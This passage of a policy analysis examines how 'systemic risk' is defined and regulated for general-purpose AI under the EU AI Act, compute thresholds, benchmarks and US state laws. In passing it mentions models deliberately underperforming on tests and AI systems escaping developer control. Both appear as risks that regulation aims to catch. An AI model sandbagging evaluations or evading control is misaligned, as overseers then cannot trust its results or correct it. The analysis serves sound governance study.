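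Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which providers make such judgements. Providers would have to record what they decided at each point and why. They could still decide as they liked, but outsiders could compare their decisions.

There is a good case for some delegation, since developers know their models best and the AI Office can check their work. Signatories must give the Office their full safety frameworks within five business days of approving them, and the Office can run its own evaluations. How much it can check depends on its staff, and in July 2025 the chairs who drafted the chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

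### Models and the systems built on them

The Code also offers the best reply to the charge of a blind spot. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models, but under its recitals, signatories should consider the systems and software into which they can reasonably foresee others building the model. They should also consider how much computing power will be available when people use it. If customers will run the model as an agent with internet access, signatories should test it that way. After release, they must keep monitoring the model, including in their own products, for example through user feedback and incident reports.

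This works less well when the developer knows less about how its model is used. A company that serves the forty banks from its own computers can study how they use the model, but a company that has published its model's parameters may not even know that the banks have it. Interactions between agents are also hard to test, because a developer can run a thousand copies of its own agent together before release but cannot reproduce a market in which they will meet the agents of many other companies.

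Dependence is harder still to address, because it is a property of the market. Tests on a model give the same results whether one lender or ten use it. The Code suggests market analyses as a source of information, but its example is about the capabilities of other models, not how many customers rely on each.

Other EU rules cover part of what the rules for model providers miss. The provider of the banks' loan-assessment system must manage the system's risks under the high-risk rules, whichever model it uses. The Digital Services Act covers chatbots on the largest platforms and search engines, as in the Grok case. Financial supervisors can oversee the technology suppliers they have designated as critical.

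The high-risk rules also have gaps. Ebers criticises them for relying on a fixed list of typical uses instead of assessing each case. Robots that talk to elderly people in care every day and apps that give exercise and nutrition advice may not be on the list. Hacker and colleagues add that many typical uses of chatbots are not on it either. A companion app that runs on an old model and has a million lonely users could therefore fall outside both the systemic-risk duties and the high-risk rules.

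The blind spot Carey identifies is real but smaller than Carey's argument suggests. It mainly affects products outside the high-risk list and dangers that arise when many organisations make the same choice. One remedy would be to give the makers of all such products their own duties. Carey acknowledges that this could overburden small firms and spread responsibility among so many companies that nobody manages the risk as a whole.

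### Training compute as a proxy for risk

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP decides which providers have these duties in most cases, so it matters how well training compute indicates danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. In a study with the same main title for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) add that compute tracks cost, so the rule falls on well-funded companies.

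Verification is possible because there are two ways to calculate the figure. One uses the number of parameters and training tokens. The other uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved.

According to Erben and colleagues, chips typically achieve between 20% and 60% of their peak speed when training language models. A run that would reach the threshold in twelve days at full speed would therefore take between 20 and 60 days. If a company's two estimates are far apart, the regulator has a reason to investigate. Benchmarks cannot provide a comparable check before training because there is no model to test yet.

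However, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a model below the compute threshold today may be more capable than one that exceeded it in 2024.

Training after the main run adds to the problem. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such technique, which teaches a model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on a model with 405 billion parameters. The original training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much. The average improvement was small, from 58.2 to 61.2 on a combined score, but they warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk.

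A count of training compute excludes inference-time computing, the computation a model does while answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of a model that reasons at length before it replies. A developer can let a model do ten times as much computation on each hard question, which may improve the answers considerably without adding to the training compute.

The threshold can also catch too many models. The chairs of the Code's safety and security chapter warned that hundreds could exceed it within a few years, although they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so the higher threshold would soon need raising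 too. Each increase would also exempt more of the efficient models that already cause concern. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and point out that the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold.

Some critics object to using compute as the measure. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, sees thresholds based only on compute as a significant shift from the Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and focused on how people use a system. Ebers argues that risk also depends on context, architecture and the quality of training, and that the threshold figure came from lobbying by France and Germany to protect their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha. That history is a reason to review the figure, but a politically chosen threshold can still be useful.

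Documented harms from weaker models are a bigger problem for compute thresholds. Image models well behind the frontier can make fake nude images of real people, and old banking software keeps failing. Any threshold low enough to catch these cases would also catch a very large number of harmless models. Compute is a good first filter for frontier capabilities but a poor measure of danger in general, so the law needs another way to reach the dangers that a threshold misses.

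### ESM3, a biological model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ESM3 falls under the Act. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through its own service, which includes safety filters.

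Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They base these judgements on the model's documentation and did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real danger, and they acknowledge that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

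If the danger is real, it is the kind the AI Act is meant to address. The Code always treats biological weapons as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider. But under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and such a model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can design proteins, predict their shapes and identify their functions, but the Act does not specify whether several tasks within one science are enough.

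The recitals offer some support for treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model, since it has more than the billion parameters they mention as a sign of generality. The Commission's guidelines weigh against this. Their criteria are more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 does not communicate in human language. The guidelines also list models of physical systems among those that are out of scope.

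Compute may be a further obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens, and conclude that it easily passes the guidelines' test. The standard approximation gives a very different result:

6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The published figure is about 165 times as high and fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The small model could have reached 10^23 FLOP only if its developers had trained it on the data more than 15 times. The version anyone can download therefore probably fails the test on compute as well as on language.

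Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. Without a new law, the Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, preferably also removing the language requirement from its guidelines. Lawmakers could also let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose, which would be more reliable but slower. Adding biological models to export controls would help against buyers abroad but not against attackers inside the EU. None of these measures would retrieve copies already downloaded.

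ESM3 is a good reason not to rely on compute and language ability to decide which models to regulate. It does little to weaken the case for regulating models, because the danger comes from what the model can do, and its developer is well placed to test that and limit access.

### Separating the risk from the duties

Hacker and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the Act's use of one definition both to describe systemic risk and to help determine which companies have duties. They would define the risk by its effects, so that a weaker model could also pose one. A separate rule would then limit the duties in Article 55 to certain models. The limit could depend on training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size.

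Lawmakers could then defend the limit on practical grounds, such as sparing small companies, giving everyone a clear rule or concentrating inspectors where the danger is greatest. They would no longer have to imply that less advanced models pose no systemic risk. A risk could also no longer lose its legal status because competitors had released better models.

The drawback is that the law would openly recognise risks that nobody has to manage. Suppose the forty banks rely on an old model from a small company. Their dependence could count as a systemic risk under the new definition, but the company would still have no duties if the limit were based on compute or size. A limit based on size could also exempt the small developer of a dangerous biological model. Providers already covered would have more risks to assess, because they could no longer dismiss discrimination by arguing that older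 models discriminate as much. The Code's chairs had asked for the opposite. Changing the definition would also need new legislation.

This fix would make the law more accurate and easier to interpret. Its effect on people's safety would depend on which models lawmakers then chose to cover.

### Two triggers for classifying a model

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators choose the models using safety benchmarks as well as the usual tests of capability. A capability benchmark might measure how well a model solves problems in biology, while a safety benchmark would measure whether it helps a user who asks for something dangerous. The study expresses its author's view, not the Commission's.

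The scheme has two stages to keep costs down. All general-purpose models would first take fairly cheap tests of general capability, along with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below a threshold and showed no problems in these checks would normally need no further testing. The others, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would take more expensive tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

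Vanschoren acknowledges that the tests are immature. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow topic, and some consist of AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Companies could also game the tests or make their models underperform on purpose. Vanschoren suggests that experts review the benchmarks about every six months, which would keep them relevant but make it harder for a company to predict whether its next model will be covered.

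The scheme's first stage would also weaken its main advantage, which is that it could catch a dangerous model that is not among the most capable. That stage would exempt many such models before anyone had tested them for specific dangers. A low minimum score would reduce this problem but increase the cost. The scheme would still not cover ESM3, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

Compute and benchmarks would work better together than either does alone. Regulators can use compute to flag a model before training, and benchmarks to correct its classification later. Neither measures how many organisations depend on a model. Vanschoren leaves that to a separate criterion based on reach.

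### Job loss as a test case

Job loss shows the limit of what a model's provider can do. Suppose the forty banks employ 2,000 loan officers. Before release, the provider gives its model several hundred old loan applications and compares its work with that of experienced officers. From this test, the provider can measure how accurate the model is, what it costs and how often a person has to correct it. By repeating the test with an older model, the provider can also estimate how much the new one adds to the risk, which matters under the comparative reading of the Act.

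Suppose the new model can do half of the officers' work to an acceptable standard. The banks may then need only 1,000 officers, or they may still need all 2,000 if cheaper assessments double their lending. The evaluation gives the same result in both cases. It also cannot show whether the banks will stop training beginners or whether dismissed officers will find other work.

The provider could learn more after release by monitoring how banks use the model. If it had identified large-scale job loss as a systemic risk under the Code, it would report its findings to the AI Office. But the provider's main remedy would be to restrict or withdraw the model, which would also stop its useful applications. It cannot retrain loan officers or pay them while they look for work.

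National governments can do both, and can change taxes and unemployment insurance if the losses grow. Their statistical offices could survey which occupations use AI. EU law already requires employers who plan collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority. The AI Act's high-risk rules help little here because they apply when a bank uses AI to decide whom to dismiss, not when AI makes the work unnecessary. Banking supervisors have a narrower concern, that lending would stop at all forty banks if the model failed. They could require each bank to keep enough officers who can assess loans without the model.

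## Whether policy needs one definition or several

A labour ministry, a banking supervisor and the EU's AI Office could each reduce what it calls "systemic risk" from the forty banks' shared model without reducing the risks that concern the other two. This is not a problem as long as everyone knows which risk the others mean. But researchers often mix the meanings, sometimes within a single article, and some now want a common definition.

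### Three studies and the meanings behind them

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed the academic literature to find which systemic risks researchers associate with AI. They adopted the AI Act's definition but took it to mean "large-scale societal risks", and noted that finance uses the term differently. They searched for work that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk", "structural harm" or "societal impact". They narrowed 1,781 documents to 86, from which they listed 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

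Several of the categories match examples in the Act's recitals, such as discrimination, threats to democracy and loss of control. Others are much harder to fit into Article 3(65), such as the difficulty of governing AI and harm to non-humans, including animals and any future AI that can suffer. Uuk and colleagues included categories because researchers had written about them, and did not judge how plausible the risks were.

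Applying the Act's definition more strictly would have shortened the list. The search covered AI in general, so a paper about discrimination by a simple credit-scoring program, which has no high-impact capabilities, could count. Using the financial meaning would have required different search terms, because the search did not include "contagion", "monoculture" or "single point of failure". It would also have removed almost everything from the list except instability in the financial system, which is part of the taxonomy's category for the economy.

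The societal meaning best fits the results of Uuk and colleagues, who concluded that systemic risks from AI typically appear at the level of society, rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate rather than arrive suddenly. However, it would exclude weapons and loss of control. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be sudden and could have a single source, yet the Code of Practice always treats it as a systemic risk.

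*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that model providers could take. The experts rated the measures against four risks from the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They worked on AI safety or in a field related to one of these risks. About 41% came from universities and 40% from non-profit organisations, but only six people (8%) came from industry.

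Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Agreement was 70% to 86% for pre-release risk assessments and 62% to 87% for pre-release audits by outsiders. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. The survey assumed a best case, in which the law required the measures, companies carried them out well and competent regulators oversaw them.

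The survey used the AI Act's meaning of systemic risk, and its choice of risks limits what the ratings can show. Uuk and colleagues also mention effects on the labour market and the environment as systemic risks, but did not ask the experts to rate any measure against these. Incident reports would probably have scored lower against job losses, because if forty banks stopped hiring trainees, there would be no incident to report. The survey also left out loss of control, which the Code later included in its fixed list.

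Even among the four risks, some ratings varied widely. Agreement that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective ranged from 51% to 84% depending on the risk, whereas for whistleblower protection it ranged only from 66% to 75%. Adding job loss or common exposure could therefore have changed the ranking substantially. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous questions would not protect forty banks that depend on one supplier. Keeping a second supplier could protect them, but the survey covered only measures for model providers, so it could not show how experts would rate this.

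A more recent study, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), combined two definitions. It looked for rules on general-purpose AI in places without a frontier developer, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the EU. One of its four subjects was the duty to assess systemic risk. It started with a definition from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. That definition concerns disruption to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy. The study added the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or disaster. A rule qualified if the risk it covered could plausibly reach the OECD's threshold or disrupt a whole sector.

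Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one such rule, although Chile and Nigeria had only proposals. In 46% of the rules, a public authority had to assess the risk. Fewer than a quarter of the rules required the assessor to share the results with a named authority. Only the EU and South Korea had binding duties in force for model providers across the whole economy.

Under the AI Act meaning, only two of the sixteen jurisdictions might count, because only the EU and South Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model itself. The subjects of the rules also suggest a much lower number, since Schwab and colleagues counted 21 rules that named fundamental rights and 21 that named cyber risks, but only 11 each for loss of control and CBRN weapons. Under the financial meaning, the most relevant rules would be those on dependence and market structure, but only two rules monitored the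 market instead of the models, both from the UK's competition authority.

Schwab and colleagues deliberately set their threshold below the EU's. They acknowledge that the EU covers their framework most completely partly because they built it from EU law. They explain their test, so readers can estimate how another definition would change the count, but someone who sees only the headline number could easily think that sixteen governments regulate the same risk as the AI Act.

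### Articles that change meaning partway through

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) begins with three groups of risk taken from an earlier report by Maham and Küspert. One group comes from unreliable models and includes discrimination and misinformation. Another comes from dual use, such as cyberattacks. It calls the third group systemic because a few powerful companies are driving the technology, which could centralise power, disrupt society and make people's political views more alike. This use of "systemic" is close to the societal meaning.

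Later in the article, Gstrein and colleagues quote Article 3(65) and use "systemic risk" in the Act's sense, without pointing out the change. When they describe the duties in Article 55, they give bias and discrimination as examples of the risks that providers must reduce, although their introduction put discrimination in a different group. A reader who remembered only the introduction might think that Article 55 was mainly about the power of large AI companies. This does not affect the legal analysis, because they quote the Act's definition before they discuss the duties.

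*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses "systemic risks" mostly for catastrophes, such as an AI system that escapes control or a stolen model that helps someone build a biological weapon. It proposes better safety documentation and clearer liability for developers, based on experience in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. The choice of meaning matters because liability needs someone to hold responsible. A court can ask whether a developer guarded its model properly, but it would struggle to decide which of forty banks was liable for a shortage of loan officers that all of them had caused by sensible decisions.

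Carina Prunkl co-wrote both the taxonomy, which follows the AI Act's definition, and the 2026 international report, whose glossary warns that the Act uses "systemic risk" differently. So unfamiliarity with the other meanings cannot explain all of the variation in usage. Specialists can switch between meanings, but the officials and journalists who rely on their results may not notice the switch.

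### The case for a common definition

A shared definition of systemic risk, based on how failures spread through connected systems, would help policymakers use lessons from financial regulation, climate policy and public health. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* says the AI Act "arguably equates" systemic risk with large-scale harm, and so overlooks how unpredictably failures spread. This criticism is somewhat unfair to the Act, because the paper quotes only the part of Article 3(65) about harmful effects and leaves out the condition about the value chain, although the Act does little with that condition.

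Hacker and colleagues offer the most developed proposal. They think a concept that people only recognise when they see it gives regulators little guidance. They derived their four criteria (scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity) by comparing definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems.

Hacker and colleagues also describe four levels at which such risks can arise:

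- *Single model:* many organisations adopt the same model, so its faults reach all of them.
- *Several models:* models with similar training data or designs fail together, or many autonomous agents fail in parallel.
- *Model and platform:* a platform spreads what a model produces, as X did with Grok's images.
- *Model and institution:* an institution builds a model into important decisions. For example, police may rely on crime predictions based on biased records, which entrenches the bias.

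The levels help identify who can act. A developer can correct a fault in its own model, but it cannot stop its competitors' models from failing in the same way. Only someone who can see the whole sector, such as a financial supervisor, would notice that danger. Some cases belong to more than one level. The forty banks, for example, share a single model and have built it into their lending decisions, so both the developer and the banks need to act.

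The criteria are less helpful for deciding what is not systemic. All three harms that Hacker and colleagues tested met the criteria, which exclude only isolated harms, such as a single biased answer or a wrong date of birth.

A large but simple harm is a harder test. If a billing program overcharges ten million customers by €5 each, the total is €50 million. But the company can refund the money, the harm doesn't spread, and society loses no more than the customers do. Only the criterion of scale clearly applies. Hacker and colleagues do not specify how many criteria a risk has to meet, so it is unclear whether the framework excludes this case.

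If a risk had to meet all four criteria, the framework would exclude some cases that any banking supervisor would call systemic. A fault that stopped all payments in a country for two days would be large, collective and quick to spread, but most of the damage might be reversible. If three criteria were enough, the framework would exclude very little. Few legislators would want to regulate automatic spelling correction as a systemic risk, but it would qualify, because it affects a huge number of people, may slowly make everyone's writing more alike, and influences language in ways nobody can fully predict.

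The criteria therefore work better as questions for a risk assessment than as a legal definition. A provider that asked all four would have to consider how a harm could spread and whether anyone could undo it, and it might neglect both if it tested only for dangerous capabilities. The criteria's breadth would also cause fewer problems if lawmakers separated the definition of a risk from the rule that determines which companies have duties, as Hacker and colleagues propose.

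*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* identifies features that the DSA and the AI Act share, and treats their systemic-risk duties as a distinctive form of regulation. Both laws require companies to assess and reduce risks to society. However, companies can follow similar procedures for different harms, so similar duties do not require a common definition.

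### The case for several meanings

Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario pointed out that a computer scientist and a lawyer can model the same risk in incompatible ways, which they call the *convergence problem*. Hacker and colleagues say the problem extends to social scientists and risk engineers, and can come from different methods and data as well as different disciplines.

For example, an engineer assessing the forty banks might calculate how often their shared model goes offline and how quickly the banks recover. An economist might examine whether their loan losses rise together, and a lawyer might compare how often the model rejects applicants from different ethnic groups. In a prosperous year without outages, the engineer and the economist could both rate the risk as low while the lawyer rated it as high. More of the same data would not settle the disagreement, because each is measuring something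 different.

The convergence problem is a good reason not to expect too much from a common definition. It is a weaker argument for having several definitions, because experts can disagree even when they apply the same law. For example, two experts could assess the same risk to an election under the DSA and reach incompatible results.

Jurisdictions can agree on a risk and still write different rules for it. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control in the jurisdictions they studied. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and for switches that stop a system at once. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's Code bars providers from proceeding under certain conditions. No two of these rules share a threshold or trigger,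 and a common definition of systemic risk would not remove the differences between them.

A better reason for keeping several meanings is that regulators have different purposes. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that a risk can be defined only in relation to the interests or objectives it would harm. A banking supervisor wants to keep credit and payments flowing, while the AI Office has to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from the most advanced models. A definition broad enough for both would give each more discretion than it needs and make it harder for companies to predict what the law requires.

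That discretion also raises a democratic problem. Hacker and colleagues report Palumbo's worry that systemic-risk management under the DSA and the AI Act has a weaker democratic basis than in finance, where supervisors work with fairly explicit mandates and indicators. A very broad common definition could make this worse by leaving officials to decide more of the difficult questions themselves.

Several definitions seem better than one, provided that people state which one they are using. In research this takes only a sentence or two, like the note in the 2026 international report's glossary. Researchers could also name a well-known harm that their definition excludes, which would show readers its limits more quickly than the definition itself. The problem is harder in law because a company may have to apply two definitions to the same product. A qualified term such as "systemic risk from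 frontier capabilities" would at least make it clear to the company's lawyers that the AI Act and the DSA require different assessments.

### Other words in American state law

Lawmakers can also avoid the term "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's rules. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold.

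As enacted in 2025, SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

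New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from CBRN weapons or from criminal conduct by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

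These definitions are easier to apply than Article 3(65) because nobody has to decide whether a risk is "specific to" advanced capabilities or whether the Union market means the economy. After an accident, investigators can count the injured and estimate the damage. The numbers help less beforehand, when a developer has to judge whether its model could contribute to an incident that injures 51 people. "Catastrophic" is also a more natural word for the dangers that concern Kierans and colleagues, and readers are unlikely to confuse it with the spread of losses between banks.

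California's precise definition covers a much shorter list of harms. It excludes discrimination, job loss, declining skills and false information, however many people they affect. It also excludes the bad loans that forty banks make because of a faulty model, even if the losses exceed $1 billion, because the fault involves none of the listed kinds of conduct. A government that wants to address these harms needs other laws, such as rules on discrimination, employment and bank supervision.

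A threshold for single incidents can also miss the kind of harm that the law is meant to prevent. If thirty related cyberattacks on hospitals each seriously injured 40 people, the total would be 1,200, but no single attack would reach California's threshold for injuries. Gomez and colleagues identify this as a gap in the incident rules, which have no way to add up related incidents that are too small on their own. They also found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.
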